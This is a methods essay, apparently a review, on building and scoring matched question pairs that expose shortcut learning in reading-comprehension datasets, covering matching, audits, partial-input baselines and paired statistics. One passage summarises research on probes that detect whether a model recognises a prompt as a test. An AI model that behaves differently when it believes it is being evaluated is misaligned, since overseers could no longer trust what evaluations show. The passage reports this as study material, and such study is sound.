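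| Dataset | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Rise in edit distance (characters) | Rise in sentence length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPLI | 7.5 | 22.8 | 0.6 |
| Figurative-NLI | 6.9 | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| Fig-QA | 4.7 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Meta4XNLI | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| FLUTE | 0.8 | 13.6 | 1.2 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri point to both overlap and length as explanations, but these figures fit overlap better. The two datasets with the largest rises in edit distance also have the largest falls in accuracy, and FLUTE is the main exception to this pattern. Sentence length rose by at most about one token, and it rose most in FLUTE, where accuracy fell least.

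Paraphrasing errors also explain some of the fall. One original sentence called a woman "Channel's muse", and Command R+ rewrote it to say that she had worked as a model for the company. It no longer followed that she was Chanel's muse, so Qwen's new answer was reasonable. It was marked wrong because the answer key hadn't changed. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri don't report how many errors arose this way.

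As in SpM-Para, only one of the two versions had gone through the paraphraser. Here too, a control paraphrase, in which Command R+ reworded each sentence but kept its metaphor, would have let the researchers separate the effect of removing the metaphor from the effect of rewording.

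## How are topic, vocabulary and question type kept the same?

When both versions of a pair come from one source item, they automatically have the same topic and question type. Their vocabulary differs only where the program deletes, adds or rewords a sentence. Researchers can instead collect different questions for the two groups and match them afterwards, for example on length, but then they have to think of every property that could matter, measure it and make it equal.

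### One source item or two collections

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compares a benchmark with questions that a language model hasn't seen, to detect whether the model saw the benchmark during training. Under its strict standard for this comparison, someone who sees only the text of a question should do no better than chance at telling which set it came from.

Randomly splitting a single collection meets this standard because each question is assigned by chance alone. Writing a new set to resemble an old one can come close. GSM1k, for example, is a set of school mathematics problems written to match the older GSM8K in how often people solve them, how many steps they take and how large the answers are. Collections from different websites don't meet the standard.

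Matched pairs don't strictly meet it either, since a reader can often see that one passage has a single date and the other has two. But every systematic difference comes from the edit, so the maker knows where to look for confounds.

Matching separate collections gets harder with each added property. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares categories of tokens (words or parts of words) with random tokens that match them on six properties, including frequency and length. When no suitable token exists, the program accepts a looser match, so some of the difference remains. Questions have even more properties than tokens. Dividing four of those properties into ten bins each gives 10,000 combinations, and both groups need questions in the same combinations.

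### Matching reasoning questions with recall questions

Nabi's comparison of mathematics problems with factual questions shows what can go wrong. It tests an idea from *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). A language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers at each layer. Hong and colleagues averaged these numbers separately for questions that mainly require reasoning and questions that mainly require memory, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a *direction*, and a prompt's position along it showed which kind of question the prompt was.

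*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a direction to train models. The method raises the reward for novel responses on the reasoning side of the direction and lowers it for responses on the memory side that are far from reasoning, so it matters whether the direction reflects reasoning or some other difference between the two groups of questions.

Nabi studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, and first compared problems from MATH-500 with factual questions from PopQA. The mathematics problems were much longer. To measure how well length distinguished the groups, Nabi used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other, with ties counted as half:

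$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_R > s_F) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_R = s_F)$$

Here $s_R$ and $s_F$ are the scores of a random reasoning question and a random factual question. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Suppose the score is length, and three mathematics problems have 40, 90 and 120 tokens while three factual questions have 12, 15 and 50. The mathematics problem is longer in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In Nabi's first comparison, the AUROC from length alone was 0.994.

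Nabi then matched each mathematics problem with a factual question of almost the same length. This left only 20 examples, too few to test a classifier that uses 1,024 numbers per prompt. For the final dataset, Nabi added two more collections, GSM8K and TriviaQA, which brought the total to 160,624 questions, or 97,477 without duplicates. Nabi sorted these by length into bins of 10 tokens and used the bins to give the two groups similar length distributions, which left 200 questions in each group. The dataset grew from 20 to 400 examples both because there were more questions to choose from and because the matching was looser.

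Nabi trained several classifiers on four-fifths of the 400 questions at a time and tested them on the rest. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| What the classifier used | Correct (of 400) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal numbers, trained on shuffled labels | 195 | 0.48 |
| Length | 259 | 0.66 |
| Word frequencies | 384 | 0.991 |
| Best single direction | 399 | 1.000 |

Matching removed most of the information that length gave about a prompt's group. Some remained, probably because two prompts in the same bin can still differ by up to nine tokens. But matching barely reduced the differences in vocabulary. A classifier given only the words in each prompt, with unusual words weighted more heavily, could still separate the groups almost perfectly.

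### What the near-perfect direction shows

The direction that Nabi found could therefore simply distinguish mathematics from trivia. Nabi accepts this and claims only that one direction separates the groups in the study. The direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. This fits a difference in wording better than a difference in reasoning.

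The direction classified 15 more questions correctly than the word classifier did, so Nabi argues that the internal numbers carry more information than word frequencies. That extra information may not be about reasoning. The word classifier learned from 320 prompts at a time and couldn't use a word that wasn't in them. The language model had already learned from its training text that "hexagon" is related to "triangle", so it could recognise a geometry problem even if the word was new to the classifier.

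Braun found a more general problem with subtracting a surface classifier's score from an internal classifier's. In simulations with no real effect, a test based on this difference gave false alarms in 3% of runs when the surface classifier had 96 features and in 99% when it had 1,200. With more features and the same number of examples, the surface classifier became less accurate, so the difference grew even though the simulated model had not changed.

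Hong and colleagues found that the same direction separated their reasoning and memory questions across subjects, question formats and languages, including English and Chinese, so a few telltale words are unlikely to explain the separation. However, the direction could reflect the quantities that reasoning questions often contain in any language. Hong and colleagues also split one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, using GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question required. This removes differences between benchmarks, but one group probably still contains more physics and the other more history.

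Xia and colleagues likewise mixed several sources and divided one mathematics dataset by GPT-4o's scores, so that their direction wouldn't reflect a single subject or language. With their training method, Qwen3-1.7B reached 68.5% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 64.6% with standard reinforcement learning. This shows that the method is useful, but the direction could still partly track mathematical wording, since that might also help a model learn mathematics.

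Nabi also found that further training with reinforcement learning on GSM8K changed the direction. The new direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453 with the old one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, although the best AUROC was still 1.00. Anyone who keeps using the original direction after further training therefore can't assume that it still marks the same distinction, whether that distinction is reasoning or vocabulary.

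### Making the comparison within items

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a similar problem in classifiers meant to detect whether a model recognises a prompt as a test. Devbunova matched 1,076 benchmark questions by length, in 30 bins, with as many ordinary user prompts, and trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to tell the two groups apart. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote user prompts in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice. The classifier labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests, so it had evidently learned to recognise the format.

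Devbunova next trained a classifier on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted purpose. The error rate on rewritten prompts fell to 7.2%. But all the informal "test" prompts came from a single dialogue dataset, so the new classifier may have learned to recognise that dataset instead of a prompt's purpose.

Reusing the same text helps keep topic and vocabulary the same. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied an existing set of test and non-test prompts that a word classifier could separate with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length. To construct directions, Noël instead placed identical task texts in prompts that presented them as either a test or ordinary use. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) does something similar for moral judgements. Both halves of each pair share the morally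 loaded verb, and a classifier that uses single words scores only 0.63.

Even when the task texts are identical, the result still depends on the edit. Noël combined six ways of presenting a text as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. Directions from the same combination but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different combinations had an average similarity of only 0.37. Adding tasks therefore made much less difference than changing the presentation.

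Pairs for reading comprehension could have the same weakness. If one translation program rewords thousands of items, the results may show only how models handle that program's paraphrases. Checking whether the gap is similar for other paraphrasers would require using several.

### Mixing versions in the training data

To study how shortcut questions affect learning, researchers need training sets with different proportions of them. The simplest fair design is to use each source item once and choose at random between its shortcut and reasoning versions. The model then trains on the same source items, with the same topics and answers, whatever the proportion of shortcut questions.

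Other ways of mixing the versions change something besides the shortcut share. If the researcher adds shortcut questions to a fixed set of challenging ones, the training set grows with the shortcut share. If the set includes both versions of every item, the share is always 50%, and each question and answer appears twice. Using the shortcut version for the first 90% of a file could tie the version to the topic, because the file may group questions by article.

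A researcher can assign versions by giving each item a random number between 0 and 1 and using the shortcut version if the number is below the intended share. Raising the share from 10% to 20% then switches only about a tenth of the items. Chance can still put slightly more "when" questions in one version than the other. The researcher can prevent this by assigning versions separately within each question type, and can repeat the experiment with new random numbers to see how much the result depends on the assignment.

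Lai and colleagues don't say how they assigned items to versions, or whether each item appeared only once. They averaged results over five training runs but don't say whether the assignment changed between runs.

Random assignment also can't separate the effect of adding shortcut questions from the effect of removing challenging ones. At a shortcut share of 90% in QWM-Para, the model trains on only about 631 challenging questions, compared with 6,306 at 0%. Its score on challenging test questions could fall for that reason alone. A researcher could check this by training another model on just the 631 challenging questions. If that model did better than the one trained on the mixture, the shortcut questions must have interfered. Lai and colleagues report no such comparison.

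### Keeping related items in the same split

Both versions of an item should be in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise, a model could learn Luther's graduation date from the shortcut version in training and then answer the challenging version from memory in the test. This would raise the score on challenging questions and make the gap between the two versions look smaller than it is.

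All items from the same article should stay in the same split too, because several can share a passage. A challenging version in SpM-Para lacks the original answer sentence, but an item made from another question about the same paragraph could still include it. If that item were in the training set, the model could have been trained on the missing sentence before the test.

Lai and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping SQuAD's original training and development sets, which Rajpurkar and colleagues had split by article. Anyone who reshuffles the pairs into a new split would have to group them by article again.

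Related items don't always change a classifier's score much. Noël found five repeated texts among 400 prompts, and keeping the copies together lowered the word classifier's AUROC only from 0.994 to 0.993. The effect could be much larger in a paired dataset, where every item has a near-copy. Devbunova's second classifier may also have benefited from copies. Its training data included both original and rewritten user prompts, and an ordinary random split could put a prompt in the training set and its rewrite in the test set.

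Holding out more than an article sometimes makes sense. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* describes a test that keeps every pair containing a particular word, such as "betray", out of the training set. With Nabi's data, a researcher could similarly hold out whole collections, computing the direction from MATH-500 and PopQA and then testing it on GSM8K and TriviaQA. Success would rule out features peculiar to the first two collections as the explanation, but not a general difference between mathematics and trivia.

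### What filtering leaves out

Strict matching and filtering make a comparison fairer but can leave an unusual set of questions. Nabi started with nearly 8,000 mathematics problems and kept 200. Most factual questions were short, so the matched set probably contains unusually short mathematics problems and unusually long factual questions. Devbunova rewrote only user prompts that a language model judged suitable for a benchmark format, so the 94.5% error rate may not apply to other prompts.

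Matched pairs have the same limitation, since the filters for QWM-Para and SpM-Para remove most SQuAD questions. Because of its overlap limits, SpM-Para compares near-copying with almost complete rewording, so a model that does badly on its challenging versions might still handle a paraphrase that keeps half the words well.

Researchers can find out how unusual the kept items are by comparing them with the discarded ones. They could count question types, topics and answer lengths in both groups, and test a model on the original questions from both groups. If the model scored 0.90 on the kept questions and 0.80 on the discarded ones, for example, the filters would have favoured easier questions.

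If the gap differs between question types, researchers can also reweight it. Suppose the gap is 0.30 for "who" questions and 0.10 for "where" questions, and 80% of the pairs are "who" questions. The average gap is then

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.26$$

If only 40% of the "who" and "where" questions in the source dataset are "who" questions, the reweighted gap is

$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.18$$

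Reweighting assumes that the surviving "who" questions are typical of all "who" questions, but the filters may have made them atypical. It also can't estimate a gap for "why" questions from QWM-Para, because the dataset contains no "why" questions.

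## How are the pairs checked, and how is a model scored on them?

A program that makes thousands of pairs will make some faulty ones, so researchers need to check the pairs before testing models on them. They can read a sample to see whether the questions make sense and whether the shortcut works. Other faults, such as a word that occurs mostly in one version, show up only across the whole dataset, so researchers need a program to find them.

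### Reading a sample by hand

Lai and colleagues drew 20 items at random from each of their two training sets and read both versions of each, 80 questions in all. They found four unanswerable questions, all of them challenging versions:

| What they checked | Passed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: answerable | 76 of 80 | 95% | 88–98% |
| Shortcut versions: the trick is enough | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% |
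| Challenging versions: answerable | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% |
| Answerable challenging versions: paraphrasing needed | 30 of 36 | 83% | 68–92% |

The last column isn't in their paper. It gives the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the share in the whole dataset. If a share $\hat p$ of *n* questions passes, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

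with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, implements this formula for right-or-wrong scores. It copes better with small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. All 40 shortcut versions were answerable, for example, and the usual formula would give that result a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval is 91–100%.

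The audit is large enough to rule out that most items fail, but too small to estimate precisely how many do. If unanswerable questions also count as failures, 30 of 40 challenging versions worked as intended (interval 60–86%). If the same range applied to QWM-Para's 766 test pairs, between about 460 and 660 would have a sound challenging version. This extrapolation is weak because the sample came from the training sets and Lai and colleagues don't report the two datasets separately. Reading about 210 answerable challenging versions would narrow the last row's interval to roughly five percentage points either side.

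The faults also affect the gap. A perfect reader who never used a shortcut would score 100% on the shortcut versions and perhaps only 90% on the challenging ones, so bad paraphrases alone could produce a gap of ten points. The other faults narrow the gap, because a model that can't paraphrase gains marks on challenging versions that don't require it and loses marks on shortcut versions where the shortcut fails. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

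Lai and colleagues don't say how many people judged each question. Studies of grammar often use many judges. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses two datasets of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be acceptable and the other isn't. About 20 crowd workers rated each of 348 English pairs, and 12 native speakers judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. The paper defines a pair's *support* as the share of judges who choose the intended sentence. Researchers could measure support for a challenging version by having ten people answer it and counting how many give the listed answer.

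Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper, but it carries the risk named in the paper's title. A model that filters challenging versions will discard some mistranslations, but also sound questions whose paraphrase it failed to recognise. Those questions are the most important to keep, and removing them would make the gap look smaller for any model with similar weaknesses.

### Withholding part of the input

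People read questions one at a time, so they can miss a pattern that only shows up over thousands of questions. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the standard way to look for such patterns:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the passage without the question.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
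3. Train a new model on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

A high score means a model can find many answers without the missing part. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran such tests on five reading datasets. One of them, bAbI, has 20 artificial tasks, and a model that wasn't given the question was right more than half the time on 14 of them. Ho and colleagues report that on another bAbI task, a model given only the question scored 91%, while the best ordinary model scored 93%. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that models given little or none of the passage beat random guessing on such tests, a result they link to general knowledge.

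With matched pairs, researchers can compare the partial-input scores of the two versions:

| Input | What sound pairs should show |
|---|---|
| Question only | The same score on both versions, because the question is the same |
| Passage only | Similar, low scores on both versions |
| First word of the question, plus the passage | In QWM-Para, a high score on shortcut versions and a score near guessing on challenging ones |

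The passage-only test would be especially useful for SpM-Para, because a model that had learned to pick a repeated phrase would do better on shortcut versions even without the question. The test in the last row checks whether the trick works where it should across thousands of items, whereas Lai and colleagues checked this by hand in 40. They report none of these tests.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if models score low on a partial-input test. Feng and colleagues showed this with SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence, and only the two code words together identified the correct label. For example, A in the first sentence meant "implies" if the second sentence had B, and "contradicts" if it had F. A model given only one of the sentences can't use the codes, but a model given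 both can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

They found a weaker pattern of this kind in the original SNLI. A model that received only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although a person can infer almost nothing about whether the sentences agree from a single noun such as "camera".

Simple matching also depends on combining the question and the passage, because it relies on word overlap between them. Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD better constructed than most of the datasets they tested, yet simple matching leads to the right sentence for most of its questions. A dataset can therefore do well on partial-input tests and still contain many shortcuts. Finding the matching shortcut requires running the matching rule on every item. A fixed rule also gives the same result every time, whereas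 partial-input results depend on the model and the random seed, as *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* points out.

A model under test might not use a pattern that another model can exploit. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks in which a model reads a log of an AI agent's work and identifies the step that caused a failure. In one set of 311 logs, a simple classifier that read each step separately found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the logs. The benchmark's makers had inserted the errors in a way that left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

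Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0, while the scores of models trained on the benchmark's own labels fell by between 31 and 99. Only the trained models had relied heavily on the lack of reasoning in those steps. Matched pairs allow the same kind of comparison for reading questions.

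### Training a classifier to tell the versions apart

A classifier can also check whether the two versions differ in ways they shouldn't. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the general method, which is to label each text by its group, train a classifier on some of the texts, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both groups come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%.

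The result depends on which part of the text the classifier receives. If it receives whole passages from QWM-Para, it may succeed by counting dates or names, which is acceptable because the pairs are designed to differ in the number of candidates. If it receives only the questions, its accuracy will always be 50%, because the questions are identical within each pair. The test is most useful on text that should be equivalent but isn't identical, such as the control paraphrase and the low-overlap paraphrase of an answer sentence. Without the question, the classifier has no direct way to tell which paraphrase repeats the question's words. If it can still distinguish them, the rewriting has probably left some difference in style.

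A convenient way to run the test on pairs is to give the classifier both texts in random order and have it choose the shortcut version. If it is only guessing, its accuracy over *n* independent pairs has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 150 held-out pairs this is 4.1 percentage points, so anything from 42% to 58% is consistent with guessing. With 1,500 pairs the range is 47.5% to 52.5%. An accuracy of 55% is therefore consistent with guessing on 150 pairs but not on 1,500, so passing with a small sample is weak evidence that the texts match. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also note the trade-off that reserving more texts for testing leaves fewer for training the classifier.

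Here too, both members of a pair must stay in the same part of the split, as *Assessment of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Accuracy via Matching* (2020), a statistics paper, also recommends. If a pair were broken up, a classifier that had memorised one passage as a shortcut version would probably give its near-identical partner the same label, which is always wrong. Accuracy could then drop below 50% and hide a real difference.

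When the classifier succeeds, its most confident predictions and most heavily weighted features help show why. Researchers should try several kinds of features, because word frequencies still separated Nabi's two groups after length matching.

### Finding words tied to one version

A simpler check looks at one word at a time. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use it to find words that predict the correct label in a dataset. For matched pairs, the label is the version:

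$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the dataset, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences in shortcut versions, and $p_0$ is the share we would expect if the word were unrelated to the version. If both versions contain the same amount of text, $p_0$ is 0.5.

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* prints this formula without subtracting $p_0$. The omission may be only a misprint, but using the formula as printed will give misleading results. A word that occurs 200 times in each version should have a *z* of 0, but the printed formula gives 20. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a test set for commonsense knowledge, prints the formula correctly and flags 83 of 3,852 words.

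Testing thousands of words at the usual significance level would produce many false alarms. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the level by the number of words, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With a starting level of 0.01 and 10,000 words, a word counts as significant only if its *z* is above about 4.9 or below about −4.9.

In matched pairs, text that both versions share can hide a difference. Suppose a maker has replaced each rival's sentence with a neutral one of the same length, and the neutral sentences overuse "often". The word occurs 400 times:

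| Where "often" occurs | Shortcut versions | Challenging versions | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sentences | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Replaced sentences | 55 | 5 | 6.5 |
| All sentences | 225 | 175 | 2.5 |

It is better to leave shared text out of the count, because "often" clearly exceeds the threshold in the replaced sentences alone but stays well below it when all sentences are counted.

This would reveal little for QWM-Para and SpM-Para as published, because one passage in each pair contains all of the other's text plus some extra, so any unshared words must be in the longer passage.

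Significance also depends on how often a word occurs. A word with 51% of its occurrences in shortcut versions reaches a *z* of 6 if it occurs 90,000 times, but it would hardly help a model identify the version, so the share matters as much as the *z*. Gardner and colleagues show that if the collection method is biased, a larger dataset has the same bias and only makes it easier to detect.

### Four outcomes for each pair

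Once the pairs have passed these checks, researchers can test a model on them. Suppose a model answers both versions of 500 items:

| | Challenging version right | Challenging version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut version right | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Shortcut version wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 320 | 180 | 500 |

The model scores 420/500 = 84% on shortcut versions and 320/500 = 64% on challenging versions, so the gap is 20 percentage points. The 300 pairs it got entirely right and the 60 it got entirely wrong add nothing to the gap, which depends only on the other two groups:

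$$\text{gap}=\frac{120-20}{500}=0.20$$

Lai and colleagues argue that when a model answers only the shortcut version correctly, it has very probably used the shortcut. The 20 pairs where the model answered only the other version correctly are a reason for some caution. The shortcut can't explain them, but random mistakes or the deletion of a sentence with helpful context can. If random mistakes affect both versions equally often, they also account for about 20 of the 120 pairs where the model got only the shortcut version right, which leaves about 100 that the shortcut explains.

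Researchers can estimate how often a model slips by giving it the same version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, comparing two samples from one unchanged model.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the gap. If the version made no difference, the 140 pairs with one right answer should split about evenly, 70 each way. The test statistic is

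$$\chi^2=\frac{(|120-20|-1)^2}{120+20}=70.0$$

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 70 practically never (*p* ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷). The 1 in the numerator is a small correction for the counts being whole numbers. Chandrahas uses this formula when at least 25 pairs have exactly one right answer, and calculates the exact probability for fewer. For example, with 12 pairs one way and two the other, the exact *p* is 0.013.

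The test doesn't show how precisely we know the gap. For that, give each pair a difference of 1, 0 or −1 and calculate the standard error of the average difference:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{120+20}{500}-0.20^2}{500}}=0.022$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so the gap is between about 16 and 24 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of questions gives a larger standard error:

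$$SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times0.16+0.64\times0.36}{500}}=0.027$$

Pairing improves precision because items that are easy in one version tend to be easy in the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty. Without pairing, researchers would need about 760 questions of each kind to match the precision of these 500 pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same questions. The method also works for F1 if each pair's difference in F1 replaces the 1, 0 or −1.

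To tell whether one model relies on a shortcut more than another, researchers should test the difference between their gaps. Suppose the second model has a gap of 14 points, also with a standard error of 2.2. Both gaps are clearly above zero, but if the models' results are unrelated, the six-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of 3.1, so its interval just includes zero. Giving both models the same pairs usually makes this comparison more precise, because researchers can subtract each pair's difference for one model from its difference for the other.

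If a model's answers vary from run to run, averaging several answers to each version gives a steadier score. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of the overall score, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. The extra answers don't count as extra pairs. Miller also advises against reducing the randomness of a model's output only to get steadier scores, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores more variable.

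### Pairs from the same article

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but many SQuAD questions share an article or even a paragraph. If one article is difficult for a model, the model may fail several pairs at once. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions. The clustered standard error was about three times as large on DROP, another reading dataset, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, which consists of school reading tests.

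Suppose the 500 pairs come from 50 articles with ten pairs each. If results within an article are unrelated, the standard error of the gap stays at 2.2 points. If all ten pairs from an article always have the same outcome, the data amount to only 50 independent observations, and the standard error is 6.9 points. Between these extremes, a correlation of *ρ* within articles multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+9\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 3.0 points.

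Researchers can allow for this without estimating the correlation, by resampling whole articles:

1. Draw 50 articles at random from the 50, allowing the same article to come up more than once.
2. Collect all the pairs from the chosen articles, counting an article's pairs twice if it came up twice, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

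This matters for QWM-Para and SpM-Para, because SQuAD's development set covers only about 50 articles. It also matters when several paraphrases come from one question, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions in that case. The paper also cites a 2026 analysis by Messing, which found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

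### Ceilings and small gaps

No model can score above 100% on shortcut versions, so the gap can't exceed 100% minus the challenging score. This makes the gap a poor way to rank models of different ability. Three invented models show the problem:

| Model | Shortcut score | Challenging score | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 98% | 90% | 8 | 0.80 |
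| Middling | 84% | 64% | 20 | 0.56 |
| Weak | 45% | 40% | 5 | 0.08 |

The strong model has a smaller gap than the middling one, but it fails only 10% of challenging versions, and the shortcut eliminates most of those failures. In the simple model of shortcut use given earlier, where the gap is *s*(1 − *k*), the last column estimates *s*, the share of items on which the model follows the shortcut. The estimate is rough for strong models because they fail few questions. With 500 pairs, the figure of 0.80 is based on only 50 failures.

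The weak model has the smallest gap, even though its reading comprehension is poor. Lai and colleagues interpret a smaller gap as a sign of stronger reasoning, which is reasonable if the score on the challenging versions has risen. But the gap can also shrink because the model has become worse at the shortcut versions. Memorised answers narrow it too, and its size depends on how many candidates a guessing model has to choose from. Researchers should report both scores alongside the gap.

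The gap can be zero even when the version changes the outcome on many items. In one comparison by Xu and Gao, GPT-4.1 and a simple word classifier were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but both were right on only 36. If these were one model's results on two versions of 163 items, the gap would be zero, although the version changed the outcome on 92 items. Publishing all four counts shows these changes.

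A gap may also fail to reach statistical significance just because there are too few pairs. Suppose a model answers only the shortcut version correctly in 64 of 500 pairs, and only the challenging version in 59. The gap is one percentage point, with a standard error of 2.2. To claim that a gap is negligible, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then show that the plausible range lies within that limit. This is called an equivalence test, and it normally uses a 90% interval. If the limit is three points in either direction, the result above fails, because its interval runs from −2.6 to 4.6. With four times as many pairs and the same proportions, the interval would be about −0.8 to 2.8, and the claim would hold.

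### Comparing models with people

A gap can also exist because one group of questions is harder for everyone. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, EACL 2024) used human answers to account for this when measuring how much models depend on seven known or suspected biases in SQuAD. One is a preference for answers close to words from the question, and another, similar to question word matching, concerns how many entities in the passage fit the question word.

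They sorted SQuAD's validation questions instead of building pairs. For each bias, they calculated a number for every question, such as the length of its answer, and split the questions into two groups at a threshold. They then drew 800 questions from each group, scored the model by exact match, and repeated this 100 times. They define *prediction bias* as the distance between the bottom of the better group's 95% range and the top of the worse group's, or zero if the ranges overlap.

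This measure is stricter than a plain gap. Scores of 84% and 64% would give a prediction bias of about 14 points instead of 20, and a true difference of less than five points or so would usually come out as zero. On the other hand, they chose the threshold that made the distance largest, which tends to exaggerate it. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| | Answer length | Distance from question words | Entities that fit the question word | Average of all seven |
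|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 12.5 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 10.9 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| T0 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 13.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Humans | 13.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The human figures come from comparing SQuAD's annotators with one another. Answer length has by far the largest effect on every model, but it affects people about as much, so the effect probably reflects the difficulty of deciding where a long answer begins and ends. Distance from question words barely affects people but clearly affects BERT-Base. T0, which had no training on SQuAD, had the highest average. Flan-T5-Large, whose many training tasks included SQuAD, was close to the human level.

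Matched pairs also need a human comparison. If a tenth of the challenging versions are unanswerable, as in Lai and colleagues' sample, people will score up to ten points lower on the challenging versions than on the shortcut versions. Only the part of a model's gap that exceeds the human gap is evidence of a shortcut.

Mikula and colleagues also tested training methods designed to reduce bias. One of them, LearnedMixin, cut BERT-Base's average prediction bias, a measure of its reliance on shortcuts, from 4.7 to 2.3 points across the six biases in that test. But the model's average score on the worse-performing groups, where the shortcut presumably helps less, also fell, from 75.1% to 71.6%.

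Better scores on other datasets didn't reliably indicate less bias either. Another method makes a model less confident on biased examples. When it was used to reduce reliance on distance from question words, average F1 on three other datasets rose by 2.8 points, but prediction bias for that feature also rose, by 1.1 points. The datasets seem to share some shortcuts. When Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on TriviaQA and tested it on SQuAD, its average prediction bias was 9.0 points, compared with 2.8 after training on SQuAD.

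## What have training experiments with such data shown?

Lai and colleagues built QWM-Para and SpM-Para to study how models learn. They found that models trained on more shortcut versions did worse on challenging ones, and that models learned to answer the shortcut versions sooner than the challenging ones. Later experiments showed similar patterns with other shortcuts, but their results differ on which shortcuts are hardest to train away. It is still unclear why models learn the shortcut first.

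These first experiments used BiDAF, with 5 million parameters, and BERT-base, with 110 million. Both are tiny by current standards, so the exact results are now mostly of historical interest.

### More shortcut versions in the training data

Lai and colleagues trained each model on ten mixtures of each dataset, in which 0% to 90% of the questions were shortcut versions. They tested every trained model on all the challenging test versions and all the shortcut ones, and averaged the results over five runs.

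BiDAF's F1 on the challenging versions of QWM-Para was 0.69 when it trained only on challenging versions and 0.55 when 90% of its training data were shortcut versions. Its score on shortcut versions stayed fairly steady. BERT scored higher overall, but its score on challenging versions also fell, and both models showed the same pattern on SpM-Para. On the Luther question, BiDAF connected "graduate" with "received his master's degree" after training only on challenging versions, but used only the word "when" if shortcut versions made up more than 70% of its training data.

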